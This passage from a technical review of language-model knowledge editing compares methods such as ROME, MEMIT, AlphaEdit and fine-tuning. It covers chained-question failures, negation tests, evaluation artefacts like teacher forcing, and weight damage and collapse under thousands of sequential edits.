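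Their evidence for the MLP part is weaker. They altered an MLP layer's output and then read the answer's probability from that same output, instead of letting the model finish its computation. Varying the position of the edited fact is a better test of the explanation, and position does matter. With PMET, accuracy was 64.3% when the edited fact came first in a two-fact question and 2.9% when it came second. The unedited model scored 50.6% and 41.7%, respectively, on the original answers.

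The repair, called IFMET, adds a second edit after PMET has changed layers 3–8. It uses a chained prompt to edit layers 16–20 at the prompt's last token. Accuracy with written reasoning on the 3,000 MQuAKE questions rose from 17.0% to 31.0%. The unedited model had scored 42.8% on the original answers, so IFMET closed a little over half of the gap.

The chained prompts use the same types of relation as the test questions, which might explain some of the gain but not all of it, because the prompts helped only in the deeper layers. On a smaller set of questions, PMET scored 15.9% and the full repair 28.4%. Editing the early layers a second time with chained prompts gave 15.1%, while editing the deeper layers with ordinary prompts gave 17.7%. Both the depth and the kind of prompt seem to matter.

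He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tried a simpler remedy. They ran ROME separately at six layers of GPT-J, from layer 5 to layer 20, and combined the edited layers in one model. Average accuracy on two-fact questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, but specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. All the improvement came from questions in which the edited fact was second, where accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. When the edited fact came first, accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

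That pattern casts doubt on the gain. When the edited fact comes second, the right answer is the new object, so a model that produces this object too readily will often be right by accident. The low specificity suggests this happened. Zhang and colleagues' repair is less open to this objection because it also improved results on questions that began with the edited fact, from 12.1% to 20.2% without written reasoning.

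Unedited deeper layers cannot explain every ripple failure either. If they did, edited models should mostly give the old answer. When Cohen and colleagues classified 200 of ROME's failures in LLaMA-7B, only 20.5% were old answers. In 45% the model gave a non-answer such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. Their questions covered all kinds of ripple effect, however. On MQuAKE questions that ended with the edited fact, models edited with PMET still gave the old answer 41.9% of the time.

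### Negations and true-or-false questions

An edited model that produces the new object too readily will probably also produce it where it is plainly wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this with negation. After an edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, they prompted the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and checked whether it still answered "English". They also asked the model to judge statements of edited facts true or false.

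The study tested nine locate-then-edit methods on two models, with 2,000 edits made in batches of 100. The table gives MEMIT's results in percent. The negation column shows how often the model produced the new object after "not", so lower is better.

| Model and dataset | Efficacy | New object after "not" | True-or-false accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
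| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, WikiCounterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WikiCounterfact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 13.6 |

Liu and colleagues argue that editing resembles an adversarial attack, a small change designed to force a particular output. The search for a new value optimizes for the output "English" and includes no examples where that output would be wrong, so it may create only an association between "Darrieux" and "English". They found that negating the sentence used for the edit made little difference. After MEMIT edits stating that something "is not" the new object, Llama-3-8B still gave that object on 81.5% of the positive CounterFact prompts.

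This last result is less surprising given how the methods work. A left-to-right model computes its state at "Darrieux" before it processes "is" or "is not", so the value the edit writes there cannot depend on which one follows. Only later computation can account for the negation, as with any fact the model ordinarily retrieves at the subject.

An unedited model might therefore also complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". Liu and colleagues report no results on this test for unedited or fine-tuned models. Their results show that edited models often ignore "not", but not that editing causes this or that locate-then-edit methods are worse than others. The 2,000 accumulated edits may also have contributed to the errors.

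The failure also varies. On WikiCounterfact, Llama-3-8B gave the new object after only 6.2% of negations when an exact match was required. By a looser measure, whether the new object was more probable than the old one, the figure was 80.3%. The looser measure is hard to interpret because either object might be a poor completion after "not".

The true-or-false test uses the unedited model only to filter the questions. Liu and colleagues dropped statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, but kept those that went from true to false. An edit therefore succeeds only if it changes the answer from false to true, which makes the test stricter than ordinary accuracy. MEMIT scored 37.3% with Qwen2.5-7B on CounterFact, so its edits changed many judgements, though far fewer than one would expect from its 93.4% efficacy.

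The test is also biased in the other direction, because every statement in it should now be true. A damaged model that answered "True" to everything would do very well. For this reason, one result for EMMET, a relative of MEMIT, looks suspicious. It scored 74.1% with Qwen2.5-7B on the MQuAKE facts, where its efficacy was only 38.2% and most other methods scored about 15%. Adding false statements would show whether such a model was answering "True" regardless of the statement.

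### Ordinary question answering

Even the efficacy scores depend on generous testing conditions. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three standard question-answering datasets. They edited the right answers into models that had got the questions wrong, then scored the edits by both the usual editing test and ordinary question answering. In ordinary question answering, the model receives an instruction and generates an answer until it stops on its own, and another language model grades the answer.

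The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-chat in percent. The first two columns test each edit on its own, and the last uses ordinary question answering after 1,000 edits made one at a time. The ROME figures are for R-ROME.

| Method | Usual editing test | Ordinary question answering | After 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 61.1 | 53.1 |
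| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The study's main result is an average of 38.5% under ordinary question answering. That average understates the locate-then-edit methods because it includes MEND, WISE and GRACE, which belong to other families and did far worse. MEND trains a second network to produce weight changes, while WISE and GRACE keep edits in added memory. The locate-then-edit methods ROME and MEMIT average about 57%. Fine-tuning fell by a similar amount, so the drop for single edits is not specific to locate-then-edit.

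Much of the gap comes from two features of the usual test. The first is teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct earlier words of the answer. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the test supplies "Wilhelm" even if the model predicted a different word, then checks whether the model predicts "Conrad". The second is cutting the model's output to the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model writes after that point.

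Yang and colleagues measured these effects on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 questions. ROME scored 98.5% under the usual conditions, and adding an instruction to the prompt lowered this to 93.0%. Removing teacher forcing then lowered it to 85.1%, and replacing word-by-word scoring with the language-model marker lowered it to 78.3%. Letting the model generate until it stopped on its own caused the largest drop, to 55.6%. With the same changes, MEMIT fell from 96.5% to 52.9%.

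The extra text was sometimes false or irrelevant, but sometimes it only repeated the right answer, which the marker was instructed to count as an error. Part of the final drop therefore occurred because the model failed to stop, not because it failed to recall the fact. A user would still notice this, but it is weaker evidence that the edit failed.

Teacher forcing can even credit a model with answers it would not produce on its own. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested unedited Llama-3-8B on the zsRE questions normally used to measure specificity. The model's answers matched the dataset on only 33% of them. On the rest, it still predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly under teacher forcing, close to the 40.6% on questions where its answers matched. Teacher forcing supplies the earlier answer tokens, so after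 "Massachusetts" a model can often predict "Institute of Technology" without relying on the question.

Generous scoring makes little difference after 1,000 successive edits. By then, ROME and MEMIT had failed almost completely in all three models Yang and colleagues tested, because new edits disrupted earlier ones and damaged the model. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but its score in Llama-3-8B was still below 30%. Fine-tuning performed much better in Llama-2-7B, but it also damaged unrelated knowledge.

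### Fine-tuning on synthetic documents

In synthetic-document fine-tuning, a language model writes many documents consistent with the new fact, and developers train the target model on these instead of on a single sentence. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with prompting and with mechanistic editing, the kind of targeted weight change that ROME and MEMIT make. They measured what they call belief depth, which includes how well a fact carries over to related contexts and whether the model represents it internally like genuine knowledge.

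Prompting and mechanistic editing failed to implant facts deeply, but training on synthetic documents often succeeded. Even with this training, facts that contradict basic knowledge of the world remained brittle, and the model represented them differently from facts it had learned in ordinary training.

Prompting did poorly here, although it succeeded on RippleEdits. The two studies test different abilities, since a model can carry a statement introduced with "Imagine that" through several inferences without treating it as true.

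The advantage of synthetic documents probably comes more from the documents than from fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on the edited facts alone gave the lowest score on MQuAKE, at 1.5%. Documents can present a fact in many settings and state its consequences, so the model may learn some ripple effects directly instead of inferring them. The comparison does not isolate the effect of where the weights change, because the methods also learn from different amounts of text.

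### Behaviour and storage

These question sets can show which answers an edit changes and how far the change extends. This is the relevant evidence for a developer who wants to correct a deployed model, provided the test also includes the unedited model and a fine-tuned one. If a model gives Spain's new capital when asked directly but the old one in a chained question, the edit has not produced a usable update, regardless of what changed inside the model.

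These tests cannot show where the model stores the fact. A wrong answer could come from an old copy of the fact in deeper layers, a new value too weak to affect the result, or general damage to the model. Zhang and colleagues could argue for the first explanation only because they also intervened on hidden states and compared edits at different depths. Even then, a successful edit in layers 16–20 does not prove that the old fact was there, for the reason Wang and Veitch gave about truthfulness.

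Good scores are just as ambiguous. The "Imagine that" prompt beat ROME on RippleEdits without changing a single weight.

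## Tests of many edits in sequence, and the mathematics of the damage

A developer who corrects a model as facts change has to edit it repeatedly. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested how this affects GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used ROME to make edits one at a time from four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts. As they went, they checked whether new edits worked, whether earlier edits still held, and how well the model performed on four standard language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews.

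### Gradual and sudden forgetting

The damage came in two stages. At first nearly every ROME edit succeeded, but the model slowly lost earlier edits, did worse on the language tasks and gave more wrong answers about similar subjects. After 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample, the model abruptly lost most of its earlier edits and failed the language tasks, and new edits began to fail too. With MEMIT, also applied one edit at a time, the sudden stage came later. In GPT-J it began after about 1,400 edits, and the model lost roughly a third as many earlier edits as with ROME.

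The edited weights moved steadily away from their original values during the gradual stage and jumped at the collapse. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the edited layer drifts until the rest of the network, trained to work with the original layer, can no longer use its output.

With ROME, however, a single edit could cause the jump on its own. When Gupta and colleagues took a fact that had triggered a collapse and edited it first, in an untouched model, that edit also disabled the model. On average, these "disabling edits" moved the weights about 400 times as far as ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues called them a fundamental limitation of ROME and found none with MEMIT.

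### The error in ROME's code

The disabling edits turned out to come from a programming error. ROME's formula uses a single key k\*, averaged over several random prefixes. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that the released code used this average in some places and the key of the bare prompt, k°, in others:

Δ = (v\* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk°)

The denominator is always positive when its two keys are the same, but it can be close to zero when they differ, and dividing by it then produces a huge update. For example, if C is the identity and k\* = (1, 1), the correct denominator is 2. If the bare prompt's key were (1, −0.9) and replaced one of the two keys, the denominator would be 0.1, and the same gap would cause a change 20 times as large.

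The corrected version, R-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout. After 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, it had an efficacy of 97.9% and a generalization score of 96.2%, compared with 62.4% and 59.1% for the original code. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) gives the same diagnosis. In one of its tests on facts known to cause collapse, consistent keys cut the worst perplexity from 26,085 to 71. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

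R-ROME removed the sudden collapses but not the gradual damage. Its specificity after the 5,000 sequential edits was 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when each edit started from a fresh model. As edits accumulated, the updates still grew and performance on the language tasks declined. This is consistent with R-ROME's near-total failure after 1,000 QAEdit edits.

### Why one edit undoes another

A small example shows why correct code is not enough. Take a matrix with one output, let C be the identity and start from W = (0, 0). Editing the key (1, 0) to output 1 gives W = (1, 0). A second edit should make the key (1, 1) output 0. It currently outputs 1, and ROME corrects this with the smallest possible change:

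W = (1, 0) − ½(1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5)

The second fact is now right, but W maps the first key to 0.5 instead of 1. Solving for both facts together gives W = (1, −1), which gets both right.

The second edit damages the first because their keys overlap and ROME calculates the second edit without any record of the first. The matrix C doesn't provide that record, because ROME never adds the edited keys to it. If the keys were at right angles, neither edit would affect the other.

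Batch editing should do less damage because it solves for all the facts in a batch together. In the QAEdit study, Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT's scores fell sharply as batches got smaller. With batches of 20, the first batch scored well at first but lost most of its gains as later batches arrived. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026), all the existing methods tested over 10,000 edits improved rapidly with larger batches.

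The earlier paper *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) found the opposite for very large batches. In its tests of MEMIT on a single layer of Llama-3, one batch of 4,096 facts had lower efficacy and generalization than smaller batches applied in sequence, though larger batches did better on specificity. MEMIT balances new facts against old knowledge, so one large batch may fit each new fact less closely. Editing facts together lets MEMIT account for conflicts among them, but a single matrix may still not fit them all.

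### AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit, published at ICLR 2025, tries to protect old knowledge by restricting the directions in which an edit can change the weights. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start from a matrix K₀ of keys for knowledge they want to preserve, which they collect from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They find the directions in which these keys barely point and build a projection P that keeps only those directions. If P removes every direction the preserved keys use, then for any change Δ

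(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the matrix gives the same outputs for all preserved keys as before. In the two-dimensional example, if (1, 0) were the only preserved key, an edit could change only the second weight. Editing (1, 1) to 0 would then turn (1, 0) into (1, −1) and leave the preserved output intact. But no edit could change the output for (1, 0) itself, so the method needs directions that old knowledge leaves free.

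The projection does not cover facts added by earlier edits. For those, AlphaEdit keeps their keys K_p and penalizes changes to their outputs. It chooses the Δ that minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

where K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values. The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the change small and the third protects earlier edits.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits, in percent. AlphaEdit made them in batches of 100.

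| Method | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact specificity | zsRE efficacy | zsRE generalization | zsRE specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 31.9 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 34.6 | 31.3 | 18.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 94.5 | 91.1 | 32.6 |

AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT depends on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.6% efficacy on CounterFact, close to AlphaEdit's 99.8%, although AlphaEdit's specificity was about 12 points higher.

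Even with AlphaEdit, specificity on CounterFact fell by more than 20 points in Llama-3-8B. AlphaEdit's guarantee applies only to the sampled keys, and only approximately, because real keys rarely leave a direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is at most 0.01.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. By 5,000 edits, CounterFact efficacy was between 48% and 49% in all four models they tested, which is about chance because CounterFact compares only two objects. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and the model also became worse at telling which requests to refuse. Strangely, GPT-J's efficacy was back at 97.8% by 10,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan could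 not rule out an evaluation error.

They also found that AlphaEdit worked well in Qwen2.5-3B but failed in Gemma-2-2B, possibly because Gemma rescales the MLP output before adding it to the residual stream. It failed in Phi-3 too, but even the unedited Phi-3 scored 46% on efficacy, so the test may not have worked.

### A sequential rule that matches batch editing

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sequential and batch editing. In Llama-3-8B, sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 CounterFact edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000. The paper's main experiments make one edit per step, a harder setting than the batches of 100 in the original AlphaEdit tests.

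They then derived a sequential rule that gives the same weights as batch editing at every step. Let W₀ be the original weights and let rᵢ = vᵢ − W₀kᵢ be the gap that fact i has to close. If old and new facts have equal weight, the batch solution after j facts changes W₀ by

Δⱼ = BⱼAⱼ⁻¹, where Aⱼ = K₀K₀ᵀ + Σkᵢkᵢᵀ and Bⱼ = Σrᵢkᵢᵀ

A further fact, with key k and gap r, adds kkᵀ to A and rkᵀ to B. Since Bⱼ = ΔⱼAⱼ = Δⱼ(Aⱼ₊₁ − kkᵀ), the new batch solution is

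Δⱼ₊₁ = Δⱼ + (r − Δⱼk)kᵀAⱼ₊₁⁻¹

The term Δⱼk is what earlier edits contribute to the output for the new key, and the rule subtracts it before making the next change. The developer has to store A and the original weights, but not a growing list of facts.

In the two-dimensional example, with K₀K₀ᵀ as the identity, the first edit gives (0.5, 0) and the second gives (0.4, −0.2). Solving for both facts at once also gives (0.4, −0.2). The rule matches the batch solution exactly, but that solution may still fit the facts poorly. Here the outputs are 0.4 and 0.2 instead of the desired 1 and 0, because the objective gives old knowledge as much weight as each new fact. If new facts count 100 times as much, both methods give about (0.98, −0.97).

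### Bounds on weight growth

Liu and colleagues also derived upper bounds on how much the size of the weight matrix can grow after t edits. They assume that no gap is longer than a constant g, that no key is longer than κ, and that the keys cover every direction to at least a degree α. In the table, μ is the smallest eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ.

The last column shows their one-dimensional example, in which a single weight starts at 0. Every edit has a key of 1 and a gap of 1, and K₀K₀ᵀ is also 1.

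| Sequential rule | Upper bound on growth | Weight after 10,000 edits in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of past edits | gt / (2√μ) | 5,000 |
| Memory of past keys | (gκ/α)(1 + log t) | 8.8 |
| Batch-equivalent | gκ/α | 1.0 |

An upper bound limits only the worst case, so a method's weights may grow more slowly than the bound allows. A constant bound doesn't guarantee that a model remains useful either, because gκ/α could be large enough to allow serious damage. Size is also a poor guide to forgetting. In the two-dimensional example, the joint solution (1, −1) is larger than (0.5, −0.5), but only the joint solution keeps both facts.

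The assumptions are hardest to defend near a collapse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps and keys can grow with the weights, in which case g and κ are no longer constant. They use this to explain why weights sometimes exploded in the experiments, so the bounds do not predict the explosion itself. The coverage assumption is also demanding. Keys in Llama-3-8B have 14,336 dimensions, more than 10,000 edits can cover, so the preserved keys must cover the rest. But AlphaEdit works only because the preserved keys leave some directions nearly empty, which would make α small and the bounds large.

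The comparison is also flawed because the one-dimensional example keeps the gap at 1 even after earlier edits have closed part of it. AlphaEdit's published formula calculates the gap from the current weights, as v − Wⱼk, which equals r − Δⱼk. If the keys and target values are fixed, this makes AlphaEdit's update algebraically identical to its batch-equivalent version. Its failure in practice must therefore have some other cause, such as how the software computes the keys and targets as the model changes.

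The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, split weight matrices in Llama-3-8B into components ordered by strength. Disturbing the strongest components harmed general abilities much more than disturbing the weak ones by the same amount. Over 2,000 MEMIT edits, the strongest directions rotated away from their original positions as the model collapsed. A filter that blocks changes to these directions kept MEMIT's zsRE efficacy at 83.5% after 10,000 edits in batches of 100. This supports their view that disturbing the strongest directions causes the collapse, although the filter also makes each update smaller.

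### The batch-equivalent rule over 10,000 edits

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the batch-equivalent rule did far better than the other sequential rules. With MEMIT's objective in Qwen3-8B, efficacy fell from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000 on CounterFact, and from 94.8% to 90.9% on zsRE. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 70% or higher. Between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits, the weights still grew by about 25% in the first edited layer and by less in the next three.

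Specificity on CounterFact was 8.8% after 10,000 edits, on a strict test that counts only the model's top prediction. In Llama-3-8B, two methods that leave the original weights unchanged scored 21.6%, and the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8%, so most of the low score there is due to the test rather than damage from editing.

The exact match with batch editing also depends on the implementation. Rounding errors build up in the fastest version, which updates the inverse of A at each step. Its efficacy on CounterFact after 10,000 edits was 81.2%, while recomputing the change from the original weights gave 91.3%, the same as batch editing. Liu and colleagues report that 10,000 edits take 9 hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT, but that time is for the fastest version.

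The proof covers edits to one layer, or to several layers with separate objectives, but not MEMIT's usual procedure, in which each layer's update changes the inputs to the next. Liu and colleagues tested the rule with that procedure in Qwen3-8B. Efficacy on CounterFact was 89.7% with target values computed on the original model and 93.8% with targets from the edited model, compared with 92.1% for batch MEMIT. The rule seems to work well in this case even though the proof does not apply.

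### Fine-tuning on all edits together

A rival approach replaces the closed-form update with fine-tuning. Earlier editing studies treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline, but in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute its poor results to how those studies trained the model. The earlier studies usually trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved to the next without revisiting it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning passes through the whole set several times.

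In the two-dimensional example, one pass through the two edits ends at (0.5, −0.5), a second at (0.75, −0.75), and a third at (0.875, −0.875). Further passes approach (1, −1), which keeps both facts. In Llama-3-8B, with 1,000 zsRE facts, switching to repeated passes raised the efficacy of one standard fine-tuning method from 75.3% to 99.7%. Training on several facts at a time also did less harm to general abilities.

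Their method, LocFT-BF, combines these changes with training in one chosen location. They tested 160 locations in Llama-3-8B and found that training almost any of them could teach the model the new facts, so they chose mainly by how well the model kept its general abilities. The best choice was the second MLP matrix in layer 22, well after the layers that MEMIT edits.

The next table compares the methods after 3,000 edits. Each cell gives efficacy, generalization and average accuracy on five general tests, in percent. Before editing, Llama averaged 57.3 on the general tests and Qwen averaged 58.5.

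| Model and dataset | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | LocFT-BF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 26.2 / 23.3 / 25.7 | 64.5 / 40.6 / 54.7 | 99.0 / 75.8 / 57.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 71.9 / 48.5 / 19.3 | 94.3 / 39.9 / 54.1 | 99.7 / 33.2 / 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 39.6 / 32.1 / 47.9 | 2.7 / 2.3 / 16.3 | 98.9 / 74.4 / 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 68.4 / 40.9 / 44.0 | 32.2 / 18.1 / 17.5 | 99.7 / 11.8 / 58.5 |

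LocFT-BF had the highest efficacy in every case and largely preserved general abilities. It generalized worse than MEMIT on CounterFact, but Yang and colleagues report that it generalized better once they added random prefixes to the training prompts, as MEMIT does. They also used it to make 100,000 zsRE edits to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with 99.8% efficacy and 57.6% generalization. The model's average score on the general tests fell by only 2.3 points.

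The comparison favours LocFT-BF in one respect, because it trains on all 3,000 facts together while the other methods receive them in sequence. Batch MEMIT or the batch-equivalent rule would be a fairer comparison. To add new facts, Yang and colleagues propose combining them with the full set and fine-tuning again, which requires keeping every past edit. Liu and colleagues included a fine-tuning baseline, which scored zero, but it trained on one edit at a time, which Yang and colleagues had identified as the problem.

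### Sequential edits and generated answers

The LocFT-BF comparison scored answers that the models generated without teacher forcing. Liu and colleagues did not test the batch-equivalent rule this way. They measure efficacy by whether the target is the model's top prediction, and they report no results on chained questions or negations. They list as an open problem "superficial editing", in which a model produces the new answer but cannot reason from it.

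Edited models can score much lower when they generate their own answers than under teacher forcing. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, applied the edits in a corrected version of MQuAKE to Llama-3.1-8B one after another. AlphaEdit scored 91.2% with teacher forcing, 60.4% when the model generated its own answers, and 7.9% on chained questions. R-ROME and MEMIT scored below 8% on generated answers.

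The batch-equivalent rule would probably also lose points on QAEdit's ordinary question answering, because it is designed to reproduce batch editing, and batch MEMIT did poorly on that test.
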